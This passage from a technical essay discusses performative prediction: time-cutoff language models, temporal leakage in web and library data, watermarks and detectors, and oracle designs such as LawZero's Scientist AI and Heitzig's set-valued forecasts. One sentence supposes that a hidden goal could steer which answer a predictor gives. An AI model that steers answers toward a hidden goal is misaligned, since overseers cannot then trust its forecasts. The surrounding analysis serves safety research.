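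*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese books. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, an English model trained mostly on Harvard Library's collections, and *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes another English model, trained on books, newspapers, patents and court cases. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) describes Ranke-4B, a family of models meant to show how people reasoned before they knew what came next. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) each describe a series of models trained on web pages, one for every year from 2013 to 2024. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word (a single character in the Chinese model), and parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

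| Model | Text ends in | Tokens of text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 | 1.2 billion | 1 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 billion | 7.2 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion | 4 billion |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1918 | 6.7 billion | up to 0.35 billion |
| talkie | 1930 | 260 billion | 13 billion |
| DatedGPT | each year, 2013 to 2024 | about 100 billion per model | 1.3 billion |
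| Kelly and colleagues' largest | each year, 2013 to 2024 | 1 trillion in all | 4 billion |

The historical models are weak by current standards but still useful. On an easy school science test, talkie scores 56% and TypewriterLM 43%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model smaller than either, scores 77%. After seeing a few Python programs, talkie wrote a decoding function for a simple cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoding function to a minus.

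Researchers check for later knowledge by measuring how surprising short descriptions of events are to a model. For Talkie, surprise rises for events after 1930, as it should, but a rise on average can hide individual leaks. Talkie names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, lists New Deal laws, and shows some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo and colleagues therefore also asked several models about 1,744 events one by one. The best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some real detail for 6.2% of events before its cut-off and 0.1% (about one in 1,168) of those after it. The low rate after the cut-off is weaker evidence against leakage than it looks, because a model that recalls only one in sixteen of the events it was meant to learn would probably also fail to recall most leaked events.

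Liu's results give a stronger reason not to certify data by testing the model, because none of the tests on the finished model revealed the later material that Liu found by searching the books.

### Wrong dates and later edits

The Chinese collections that Liu used give no publication dates. At first Liu dated many of the books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This rule matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of 502 to 557. When Liu gave the model trained on these books a list of imperial reigns ending with the one current in 1840, the model added the next reign, which began in 1851.

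Liu then re-dated the books and deleted paragraphs that contained certain late names. A later search for those names found almost none, but this showed only that the deletion rules had run. A search for other signs of late text found at least four whole books from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

Library catalogues give dates, but these can be wrong too. Kocur found 13 scans from lending collections that hold modern editions, and the catalogue's date field had flagged none of them. Searching for modern years was also unreliable, because scanning software had turned 1289 into 1989 in an encyclopedia, and a genuine document from 1908 mentioned 1968 as the year a loan ended. By his count, known later text from one of his two sources still makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus, or at most about 12 million words. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's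 knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a series of volumes that the catalogue dated by the year the series began.

Web pages are even harder to trust, because their owners can rewrite them without changing the date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the date limits that researchers use when they ask an AI to "forecast" events that have already happened. For 393 questions about such events, they limited Google results to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41% a page gave away the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

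Some of these were old pages that their owners had kept updating, such as a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. On others, the article was unchanged but a sidebar linked to recent news. One page had a last-updated date of 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. The leaks made a forecasting model look far better than it was. On 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, the model's average squared error was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with the leakiest ones. Always answering 50% would give an error of 0.25.

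Leakage also increases with the age of the question. Later information appeared in about 46% of the Google results for questions from 2021 and 2022, and in 27% of those for questions from 2025, probably because people had less time to edit those pages. The longer a developer waits to gather "pre-2022" pages from the web, therefore, the more later edits those pages will contain. Filtering reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing AI forecasters, found that 137 of 10,000 search results still stated later facts after filtering.

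All these audits look for later facts, which a reader can recognise. If a page's owner asked an assistant last month to make an old article clearer, the new wording might contain no fact that anyone could date. Luo and colleagues similarly point out that social values from after 1913 could have entered their model without showing up in any test of events.

The date a web archive copied a page is much safer to rely on than a claimed publication date. Yan and colleagues filtered pages by copy date. A page copied in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s but not in 2016, so the copy date can only make a page look newer than it is. Kelly and colleagues describe the dates in the same family of data as publication dates, which would not give this protection. For a developer worried about ChatGPT's influence, Yan and colleagues' 2021 model would be a better starting point than their 2022 one, whose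 data could include pages from ChatGPT's first month.

### Choosing and transcribing old records

Even correct dates cannot rule out influence on the selection of records, because somebody working after deployment usually decides which old ones to collect. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. The pages may not have changed since 2018, but the search engine ranked them using later information.

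AI models already help choose which older texts are used for training. Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify 9,643 books by title, category, length and opening characters. None of Claude's words entered the training data, but its classifications helped determine which books did. Yan and colleagues used one recent AI model to pick documents from each year and another to turn them into questions and answers for further training. The questions and answers could contain only words from the source document and common function words, so the 2013 model learned from old words that recent models had selected and arranged.

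Transcription can also alter the content. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription tools are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts into old pages. Levine and colleagues are therefore developing their own transcription system, which they call vintage.

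Ordinary obstacles also have large effects. The Polish National Library holds the best newspapers of Kocur's period, but its text service required a login when he collected his data in the summer of 2026, so his corpus has none of that text. His cleaning program also dropped lines with too few alphabetic words, and those lines held 52% of the digits. A model trained on the remaining text would be exposed to fewer price lists than a reader of the time was. Göttlich and colleagues report a broader concern that historical models reflect which documents survived, which were digitised and which languages dominate.

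A developer can avoid much of this by preserving a whole collection before deployment instead of dating its items one by one afterwards. A hospital could back up its database the night before the score goes live, which would lock in both the contents of the records and which records are included. El Lahib and colleagues likewise recommend using frozen, time-stamped copies of the web for forecasting tests. Such copies exist from before ChatGPT, but developers still filter them with present-day tools before training.

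### Tools that trace authorship

If developers could certify newer records individually, they would not need a cutoff date. Several tools are meant to show where a text or image came from.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model's developer adds to its output. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would fall in the favoured halves, give or take 7. A count of 140 would be overwhelming evidence of the watermark. A count of 100 would be much weaker evidence that no model was involved, because someone may have paraphrased the text or used a model without a watermark.

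Detectors look for statistical signs of AI writing without a key. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. If AI wrote half of all new pages, then 5 AI pages and 49.5 human pages in every 100 would pass, so AI would have written 9% of the pages the developer keeps.

A human-authorship label usually rests on the author's word, but signed metadata can be checked. A camera or a publisher's software attaches a digital signature, which shows who holds the signing key and that nobody has changed the file since. If an independent service also signs the time, the file has a date that is very hard to forge. This could be valuable for future predictors, because records signed today will be provably older than any predictor deployed next year.

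Apart from the signed date, these tools are meant to identify who or what produced a text. They do not show whether its author consulted a predictor or picked up a chatbot's vocabulary without noticing, as some podcast speakers apparently did. They can also reject good data. An accurate AI transcription of a letter from 1900 counts as AI output, although no predictor influenced what the letter says.

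People often compare text from before ChatGPT to low-background steel. Steelmaking uses a lot of air, and after the first nuclear explosions in 1945 that air carried traces of radioactive material into the metal. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors therefore sought out older steel, some of it from sunken warships. The comparison fits in that both materials are valuable because of when they were made, and nobody can make more of either.

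The comparison with steel made before nuclear weapons testing fails in a way that matters for certification. A physicist who doubts the age of a steel plate can measure its radioactivity and, if the reading is low enough, use the plate whatever its age. A predictor's influence leaves no such trace in a record. Two patients may have identical entries in a hospital's database even though one received extra care because of a score and the other was never at risk. The contamination of steel also fades. Cobalt-60, one of the contaminants, loses half its radioactivity every 5.3 years, and most countries have stopped testing nuclear weapons in the open air. Ordinary new steel is now clean enough for many uses, while the use of predictors is still growing. Old records also can't replace new ones as old steel can replace new steel, because text from 1940 cannot describe 2026.

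### The cost of freezing

How much a model loses by training only on old records depends on what people use it for. Yan and colleagues trained their yearly models in the same way on similar amounts of text. The average score on seven tests was 39.4 for the model with data up to 2013, 40.1 for 2017 and 41.8 for 2024, a gain of only 2.4 points over eleven years. But these tests cover things that change slowly, such as common sense, school science and following instructions. When asked about Claude Code, a product from 2025, the 2024 model made up an answer.

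Levine and colleagues tested a longer gap by comparing Talkie with a model of the same design trained on modern web pages. The modern model did better, but its lead shrank by roughly half when they left out questions that would make no sense in 1930. The two models did about equally well on understanding language and handling numbers. The researchers suspect that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects explain part of the remaining difference.

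Kelly and colleagues conclude that limiting training data to before a set date reduces performance very little if the model is large enough. That is optimistic, since their largest model averages 58% on seven reasoning tests, compared with 69% for Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size without a date limit. But the gap can hardly be due to outdated data, because their data run to the end of 2024.

Relying on older records is a bigger problem for forecasting. FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters, says that testing them on events from a year or more ago would require the previous generation of language models, at a drastic loss of quality. Some of that loss comes from older designs and smaller training runs, which a developer could avoid by training a new model on old text. The supply of such text is large. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can expand their historical collection to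 well over a trillion tokens.

The faster patients and treatments change, the more a hospital loses by relying only on records from before it deployed its score. The hospital can find out how fast they are changing only from new records, where a change in the population can look the same as a reaction to the score, as with the settled queue.

### Current news as input

A frozen model can still use current information if people supply it with their question. Yan and colleagues tested this by having each yearly model classify company headlines from the following year as good or bad for the share price. A portfolio that bought on good news and sold on bad would have earned strong returns before trading costs, although no model had been trained on text from the year of the headlines it classified.

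Headlines that users give a frozen model are influenced data if people at the newspapers or the companies they cover have been consulting predictors. Freezing the model keeps such data out of its training, but the data can still change its answers. Suppose an assistant tells many people that a bank looks shaky, and newspapers report their alarm. The next person to ask gives the frozen assistant those reports, which it may treat as independent evidence that the bank is in trouble.

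In the office queue example, a frozen rule could forecast 100 on the first day and repeat the latest count after that. If each person in the forecast still keeps half a person away, the forecasts settle at 66.7, the same value they reached when the developer retrained the model after every count. To do better, the rule would have to allow for the effect of its own forecasts, and the counts from before deployment contain no example of that effect.

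## The view that influence should be modelled, not removed

A developer who can't remove a predictor's influence might train a model on influenced records and have it estimate the influence's effect. In the office queue example, anyone who knows the forecast and how strongly people react to it can use the first day's count of 50 to calculate the undisturbed queue of 100. On this view, a developer needs to know which answers people saw and how they react to them, but doesn't need clean records.

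The most developed proposal of this kind is the Scientist AI, a system that the organisation LawZero is building.

### A predictor trained on a closed dataset

Bengio and colleagues describe a predictor that takes a statement, such as that it will rain in Montreal on a certain day, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Training should bring its answers as close as possible to the Bayesian posterior, which is what someone would believe after starting from stated initial beliefs and taking correct account of all the data. The initial beliefs, written P₀, give some probability to every causal model of the world that the system can express, and favour shorter models. Each model then gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the dataset Dₙ, a list of n observations. For a question about y given x, the target is

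Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Nothing that happens after the list closes can change this number.

Before training, software labels measurements, program outputs and proved theorems in the data as facts. It records everything else as a claim made by a particular source on a particular date, and the predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues set out what this software must achieve but do not provide a finished method.

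The labels are meant mainly to stop the predictor from imitating people, but they could also help with text that a predictor has influenced. Suppose three analysts report that a bank is short of cash. Each analyst is right 80% of the time, and the claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand. If the analysts worked independently, each report multiplies the odds by four, which brings them to 64 to 1 (a probability of about 98%). If all three repeated the answer of one assistant that is right 80% of the time, the odds are only 4 to 1 (80%). A predictor with the right causal model could keep the three reports and count them as one, whereas a developer who wanted to remove the influence would have to discard them all.

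But it would have to infer the copying, because the reports might not mention it, just as most analysts in Anthropic's trial did not mention the agent.

### What was true and what got recorded

Bengio and colleagues use separate variables for the two ways an answer can affect a dataset. For each entry in the dataset, a selection variable specifies which statement was recorded, and another variable specifies whether that statement is true. The predictor can therefore learn that an answer changed what people wrote down without inferring that it changed the facts.

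In the archive example, historians scanned 80% of the letters that mention a drought and 20% of the rest, which gave 80 and 180 scans. A model that includes these rates can divide each count by its rate to recover the original 100 and 900 letters, and so the true share that mention a drought, 10%. But someone has to know or estimate the rates, which is easy with a catalogue and hard with the whole web.

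The design also requires that the answers of the version trained on Dₙ not be causes of the facts recorded in Dₙ. A developer can guarantee this by closing the dataset before releasing any of that version's answers. The developer may record any later effects of those answers as ordinary observations in a larger dataset for a later version.

Suppose a developer trains version 1 on a million observations, deploys it for a year, and trains version 2 on those observations and a million more. Version 1's answers cannot have caused anything in the first million, but they may have caused much of what is in the second. The rule allows this because it requires only that version 2's own answers did not cause any of its training data. The developer therefore has to certify only the date the dataset closed, not that any observation is free of earlier versions' influence. Certifying that date is as easy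 for a billion-user assistant as for a hospital score.

However, the rule only makes it legitimate to train on influenced data. The predictor may still fail to separate the influence correctly from everything else that changed during the year.

### From unread answers to answers as actions

An earlier paper on the design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), suggested wording questions to avoid self-fulfilling answers. People would ask how probable an event would be if the answer had no effect, for instance because someone deleted it at once. In the queue example, the answer would be 100. A counterfactual oracle learns to answer the same question from cases in which its answers were erased, but here the erasure is only imagined.

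Asking a predictor to assume that nobody reads its answers can leave the probability it must estimate undefined. A conditional probability is the probability that the premise and the event both hold, divided by the probability of the premise. If the data imply that people always read the answers, the premise has probability zero, so the ratio is 0/0 and any answer satisfies the training objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats this as a danger because a hidden goal could influence which answer the predictor gives.

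Hubinger and colleagues had already suggested a remedy in 2023. People would commit to ignoring the predictor's output whenever a true random number generator produced a certain number, and the question would assume that this number had come up, which would make the premise unlikely but not impossible. So even a question about a hypothetical unread answer works best if people really would leave some answers unread.

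The 2026 design treats releasing an answer as an action, written do(answer = q), and the predictor learns to forecast what would follow from it. Setting a patient's score to 90% by hand may prompt a nurse to call, but it does not change how ill the patient already was. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that setting an answer can change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past.

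*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, similarly describes the training questions as being about how probable an event would be if the predictor answered q, while allowing that it may give a different answer. The paper adds that ensuring accurate evaluation of these hypothetical cases "remains an open problem".

### Several consistent answers, or none

The predictor can evaluate any proposed answer, but something has to decide which one to release. Bengio and colleagues give this job to the scaffold, ordinary program code that surrounds the predictor. It looks for an answer that satisfies

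q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

where Q is the predictor's estimate. In words, the predictor must still give the answer q after allowing for the effect of releasing q. This is the self-consistency condition that Grunberg and Modigliani studied, except that the scaffold can search for a solution before anyone sees a forecast. For the queue, a predictor that knows how visitors react would lead it straight to 66.7, without several rounds of wrong forecasts.

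The condition may have several solutions, as in the earlier example of bank runs, where 10%, 60% and 90% were all self-consistent. The scaffold then has to choose by a written rule that auditors can inspect, such as taking the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm, which would presumably be 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues mention the possibility of instead choosing the answer that commits least about the future.

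If no answer is self-consistent, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. In the earlier office example, 90 people come if the forecast is below 70, and 40 come otherwise. A forecast of 69 would be off by 21, because 90 people would come. A forecast of 70 would be off by 30, because only 40 would come, and every other whole number also gives a larger error than 69. The scaffold would therefore publish 69, even though that forecast is known in advance to be wrong.

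The predictor has no such freedom, because there is only one posterior probability for each proposed q. The ambiguity arises only in the scaffold, where people can more easily inspect how it is resolved. But someone who chooses a forecast of 10% over 90% for a bank still helps decide whether it survives.

### A range instead of a number

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Jobst Heitzig objects both to predictions that assume the predictor has no influence and to letting the predictor choose among self-consistent answers. Someone who asks how likely an event is on the assumption that she never learns the answer makes that assumption false by reading the reply. If the outcome depends on what she believes, the reply then describes a situation she is not in. Heitzig also thinks influence is the reason to consult a predictor at all, since people ask in order to act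 on the answer. His worry is that the predictor can choose which self-fulfilling answer to give.

His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also see the answer, and their money and everyone's effort depend on it. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that figure correct. With no announcement, the chance is 40%.

Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities instead of one. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on any part of it or had no answer to act on. Many sets may meet this condition, so the predictor reports the smallest, which a theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees exists.

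In the startup example, the set must contain 40%, the chance if no answer is given. Under the reaction Heitzig specifies for single numbers, announcing 40% would lower the chance to about 31%, announcing 31% would lower it to 23%, and announcing 23% would lower it to 17%. The sequence approaches 10%. If the report has to be an unbroken range, and announcing a range never has a more extreme effect than announcing some single number within it, the answer is "10% to 40%".

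This leaves out 80% and 90%, which nobody would reach by starting from 40%. A second version of the rule includes every self-consistent number and would report "10% to 90%". Heitzig leaves open which version is better. The scaffold's designers, rather than the scaffold, therefore have to choose, and the choice could be between a pessimistic report and a nearly uninformative one.

The rule can also hide a good answer. The table applies the rule to two earlier examples, under the same assumption about how people react to ranges.

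| | Noon queue | Profit of a fictional company |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast if nobody reads it | 100 | 6 |
| Self-consistent forecast | 66.7 | 10.5 |
| Smallest self-consistent range | 50 to 100 | 6 to 10.5 |

Only one number is self-consistent for the queue, so there is no discretion for the scaffold to remove. The rule still replaces an exact forecast with a range 50 people wide, because if a reader picked 100 from the range and acted on it, only 50 people would come. Heitzig's proposal therefore looks more useful when predictions are self-fulfilling and have several solutions than when they are self-defeating.

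Heitzig's method and that of Bengio and colleagues both assume that the reaction to each possible answer is known. Heitzig lists estimating these reactions as an open question, because anyone can observe only the outcome of the answer people received.

### Why a log of answers may not be enough

The obvious way to learn the reaction is to record every answer next to its outcome and add the answer to the model's inputs. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when this succeeds. They wanted to recover

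M(x, q) = E[Y | X = x, do(answer = q)]

which is the average outcome for people with characteristics x if they receive the answer q. They proved that it cannot be recovered in general when the answer is a fixed function of the characteristics. Everyone with the same x then gets the same q, so the records never show what a different answer would have done.

Suppose a hospital's score equals each patient's readmission risk in the old records, and patients are now readmitted at half that rate. The score may have prompted extra care that lowers risk by half a percentage point for each point of score. Or a new drug may have halved everyone's risk, while the score had no effect. Both explanations fit every record the hospital has, but they imply different readmission rates under a new model that gives lower scores.

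| Old risk | Score shown | Readmissions if the score prompts care | Readmissions if the drug halved the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 20% (new model) | 30% | 20% |

More records of the same kind would not help, even with a perfect Bayesian predictor. Each new record is equally likely under both explanations, so it doesn't change their relative odds. If the prior favoured neither, the predictor would give 25% for the last row even after learning from millions of patients. That figure would accurately reflect its uncertainty but would be a poor guide for a hospital deciding whether to switch models. Bengio and colleagues' argument for accuracy assumes that data become steadily more informative about the true causes, which may not happen with a log of this kind.

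Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found three situations in which the effect can be recovered.

The hospital can test the score's influence by adding or subtracting 10 points at random, so that some patients with an old risk of 40% get a score of 30% and others get 50%. If the score prompts care, 25% of the first group and 15% of the second return. If the drug explains everything, 20% return in both groups. The hospital can draw conclusions only about scores within the range it has tried, so varying scores by 10 points can't show what a 30-point drop would do.

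If a score depends on risk in a more complicated way than the outcome otherwise does, a hospital can estimate the score's effect, but only by assuming how risk contributes to the outcome. Let x be the old risk in percentage points, and suppose the score is x²/50 and the outcome is x minus half the score. A patient with x = 10 has a score of 2 and an outcome of 9, and one with x = 20 has a score of 8 and an outcome of 16. If the hospital knows that risk and score each contribute in proportion to their size, these two patients are enough to show that each point of score lowers the outcome by half a point. But if risk could contribute along a curve, the formula x − x²/100 fits just as well and gives the score no effect. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, so the estimated effect depends on the assumption about risk.

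Many hospitals act only when a patient's risk score passes a threshold. Patients just above and just below it are nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes there shows the effect of crossing it. If 29% of patients just below a 30% threshold are readmitted, and 16% of those just above it, the extra care prevents about half of readmissions near the threshold. Applying that result to much sicker or healthier patients requires assuming that the effects of illness and score add together. The comparison also fails if patients exaggerate their symptoms to get over the threshold.

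The researchers tested this on census income data with simulated reactions added. In one test with 200,000 people, the predictions were a fixed linear function of the inputs. Including them in the model made its forecasts under a new predictor worse than leaving them out, because the model attributed the whole relationship to the predictions. When the researchers added even a little random noise to the predictions, the model did as well as one trained directly on data from the new predictor. But they wrote the reactions themselves and kept them simple, so the results confirm the mathematics and provide little evidence of how easily real reactions can be learned.

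All three results also need a log of the predictions, which benchmark datasets rarely contain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress this requirement too. A hospital can store each score beside the patient's outcome. An assistant's developer can store its answers but usually doesn't learn what happened next, or who else heard them from the person who asked.

Finally, the results assume that a prediction affects only the case it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) includes this assumption in its definition of outcome performativity, which requires a person's outcome to stay the same when the model's predictions for other people change. House prices violate the assumption because an estimate for one house affects what the neighbour's house sells for. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that changing one person's prediction then has a different effect from deploying a new model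 for everybody. Their method can capture some of the difference if neighbours tend to be alike and receive similar predictions, but it does not separate the effect of a person's own prediction from the effect of the neighbours' predictions.

### Samples that have already reacted

In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask what a developer can guarantee while assuming almost nothing about how people react. In one of their examples, a developer tests a route-planning app in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. The San Francisco drivers change their routes because of the app's forecasts, and the developer retrains the app on the resulting data. The researchers want to know how badly the app might then perform elsewhere.

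In the worst case, the test results are misleading because drivers in the test trust the app and make its forecasts come true, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite. The developer then sees a small error in the test and a large one after release.

Rodemann and colleagues proved upper limits on the error that contain a term for ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows, and a term that grows with the largest share of people in the sample whose data change in any round. If that share stays the same however large the sample is, the limits never shrink to zero. The researchers call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. A developer therefore cannot count on a billion users to make up for the influence, because more users reduce only the sampling error.

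German employment records illustrate the limits of the theory. Job centres may use a predicted risk of long unemployment to decide who gets training, and the training can then make the prediction wrong. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, the records of 1,816, or 3%, changed within 14 days. The theory guarantees, with 95% confidence, that a model retrained on the changed records would have an error on the whole population at most 0.30 above its error on the sample. Error is measured by the logarithmic score, under which predicting 50% every time gives an error of 0.69. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of that 0.30, and the changed records for the other 0.29.

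So a 3% change uses up nearly all of a very loose guarantee. The figures are an illustration, since the records contain no past predictions and many of the 1,816 changes may have been unrelated to any prediction. A developer would face the same difficulty in counting m, because a driver who takes a new route may have read the forecast or may have moved house.

Under the theory, the first model, fitted before anybody reacted, has the best guarantee, but the altered samples still help estimate how many people will react after release. Suppose 80, 50 and 50 people out of 1,000 react in three rounds. Using only the worst round, a developer could say with 95% confidence that no more than 9.4% of the population reacts. Pooling the rounds gives 180 out of 3,000 and lowers the limit to 6.7%. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original model and using the altered data to work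 out how far to trust it.

This is a compromise between relying on old records and modelling the influence. In the theory, however, predictions cause every change in the population. If patients are also getting older, the first model goes out of date for a reason that its guarantee does not cover. A developer also cannot tell from the number of people who react which way their outcomes move, so the number can be used to widen a margin of error but not to correct a forecast.

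### How much randomness modelling still needs

A developer who varies a predictor's answers at random knows why they differed. Accidental variation can sometimes be used instead, since thresholds, version changes and noisy inputs may all give similar people different answers. But estimating the predictor's influence this way requires an assumption about what else differed between those people, and the records can't confirm it.

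Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose doing this before training a predictor. While collecting the first data, the developer gives each case one of two predictions by coin toss and compares the outcomes. They also derived how many cases this takes. If the outcome happens at rates r₀ and r₁ under the two predictions, and s is the sum of the rates, each group needs about

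N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2(r₀ − r₁)²)

| Outcome rates under the two predictions | Cases in each group |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 41 |
| 21% and 20% | 12,500 |
| 20.1% and 20% | 1.2 million |

These trial sizes are minimums, at which the expected difference only just reaches the usual threshold for significance, so a trial would miss a real effect about half the time. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the effects that are too small to detect with a given budget "regions of indistinguishability". Their test also assumes that everyone reacts the same way, so it would not detect the influence of a prediction that helped some people and harmed as many others.

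A hospital could hardly tell doctors at random that a patient is dying, but it could more easily move a score by a few points, or vary it only near the threshold, where the right decision is uncertain anyway. Small variations give less information about the score's influence, but every patient still gets a score.

Altered scores also can't entirely replace withheld answers. Moving a score from 40% to 35% shows how doctors respond to different scores, not what they would do without one. The Scientist AI needs an estimate of what happens without an answer because its guardrail, a safety check in the scaffold, compares the risk of harm if it releases an answer with the risk if it does not. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but estimates a 30% chance that releasing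 this figure would lead to harm, so the system returns no prediction. Heitzig's range likewise starts from the outcome without an answer.

The system's refusals would provide some cases without answers, but not a representative sample. The guardrail withholds answers predicted to do harm, so comparing those cases with the rest would be biased in the same way as comparing untreated patients with treated ones when treatment wasn't assigned at random. A developer who wants an unbiased estimate of what happens without an answer still has to withhold some harmless answers at random.

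Modelling can, however, produce a more precise estimate from a small number of withheld cases. In the earlier example of a hospital that withholds 1% of its scores, a year's 200 withheld patients give the readmission rate only to within about 7 points. If the effect of showing the score stays constant for five years, the hospital can estimate that effect from all 1,000 withheld patients and add it back to the current rate among patients with scores, which reduces the margin to about 3 points. If the effect changes during those years, perhaps because doctors come to trust the score more, the estimate will have an additional error that the margin does not include.

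Bengio and colleagues rely on a broader assumption of the same kind. Their design requires every future event to follow a causal mechanism that also governed some past event, so that the predictor can reuse what it has learned. Before giving any answers, a new predictor could then learn from how people reacted to weather forecasts, opinion polls and doctors' prognoses. But people may not react to an AI as they do to a human. In Naito and Shirado's study, which used everyday stories, people deferred more often to a human expert's prediction than to an AI's.

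Bengio and colleagues suggest creating "toy opportunities for performative prediction" and adding the results to the dataset to supply evidence about the predictor's own effects. These would be small experiments in which an answer changes an outcome that the developer can observe. For a hospital score, the experiment can closely match real use, with the same doctors, the same kind of patient and a single number to vary. For a general assistant, the experiment would differ much more from real use. A game in which fifty people respond to a forecast may teach a predictor that a forecast can make itself false, but not how a country would respond to a forecast of its own election.

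## Whether withheld cases stay clean when a predictor is used everywhere

Some developers train on withheld cases, and others use a few of them to estimate a predictor's influence. Both treat these cases as a sample of the world without the predictor. That is right only if the predictor's answers in other cases don't affect the withheld ones.

Statisticians call this the no-interference assumption. Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, trace it to David Cox in 1958 and its usual modern form to Donald Rubin in 1980. Let aᵢ be the answer in case i, and a₋ᵢ the list of answers in all the other cases. The assumption is that

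Yᵢ(aᵢ; a₋ᵢ) = Yᵢ(aᵢ; a′₋ᵢ)

for any two lists a₋ᵢ and a′₋ᵢ. The outcome of a withheld case would then be the same whether the predictor answered everybody else or nobody else. Influence that breaks this rule is spillover, and it can travel through staff, prices, imitation, training data or other predictors.

### How influence reaches a withheld case

Suppose a hospital has 100 similar patients, each with a 40% chance of readmission without a follow-up call and a 20% chance with one. The nurse has time for 50 calls. Before the hospital has a risk score, she picks patients roughly at random, and 30 of the 100 are readmitted. Once she has the scores, she works down a list that leaves out patients whose scores the hospital withheld. Those patients now get no calls, and 40% of them are readmitted. The hospital wanted to learn the risk under ordinary care, which was 30%. Withholding more patients'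 scores would make the 40% estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 30%.

Imitation has the opposite effect. If doctors applied what they had learned from the score to withheld patients, and three in four of those patients got a call as a result, 25% of the withheld group would return. The two kinds of spillover could also cancel out, in which case the hospital would get the right figure by luck.

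People who never meet influence each other through prices. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020) measured this on Airbnb in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*. The company raised the guest fee on some listings and lowered it on others. Guests put off by a higher fee could book a cheaper listing nearby, so the comparison exaggerated how much a general fee increase would reduce bookings. The researchers ran two experiments at the same time, randomly assigning fees to individual listings in a quarter of the market and to whole clusters of listings that guests tended to view in the same search in the rest. By comparing the results, they estimated that spillover accounted for 32.6% of the effect in the individual-listing experiment, which they call a lower bound.

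Their other trial tested a predictor, the algorithm that estimates how likely a home is to be booked on a given night and suggests a price to its host. The estimated share was 54%, but this trial was too small to rule out zero.

Training data can also carry spillover. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a field test of two recommendation algorithms that learned from a common pool of data. In that test, users of the new algorithm engaged more with recent content, and the old algorithm then learned from their behaviour too. Brennan, Lin and Peng (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, confirmed this kind of bias in a large test on a global service. Training each algorithm only on its own users' data reduces the bias but leaves each with less to learn from. An assistant's developer has even less control,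 because people who use a rival assistant write text that ends up in everybody's training data.

### Two predictors that withhold independently

Armstrong and O'Rourke warned that consulting a second predictor after the first one's answer is erased can spoil the result. Let F be the outcome, and let E₁ and E₂ be the events that predictor 1's and predictor 2's answers are erased. A developer wants to know E(F | E₁, E₂), the average outcome when nobody sees either answer. But predictor 1 is trained on every case in which its own answer is erased, so it learns E(F | E₁), which includes any influence from predictor 2.

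A single team can forbid people from asking again after an answer is withheld. Separate developers can't rely on that rule, because each may withhold answers at random without telling the others. Each predictor then learns mostly from cases in which the public heard another predictor's answer.

The size of the problem is easiest to see with numbers. The following illustration is not a published result. It uses Armstrong and O'Rourke's fictional company with a baseline profit of 6, which earns 4.2 plus 0.6 times any forecast that people see. Two identical predictors each withhold 1% of their answers. The public follows whichever forecast it hears. When predictor 1 withholds its answer, predictor 2 has published one 99% of the time, so if both forecast q, the average profit in predictor 1's withheld cases is

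0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6q) + 0.01 × 6 = 4.218 + 0.594q

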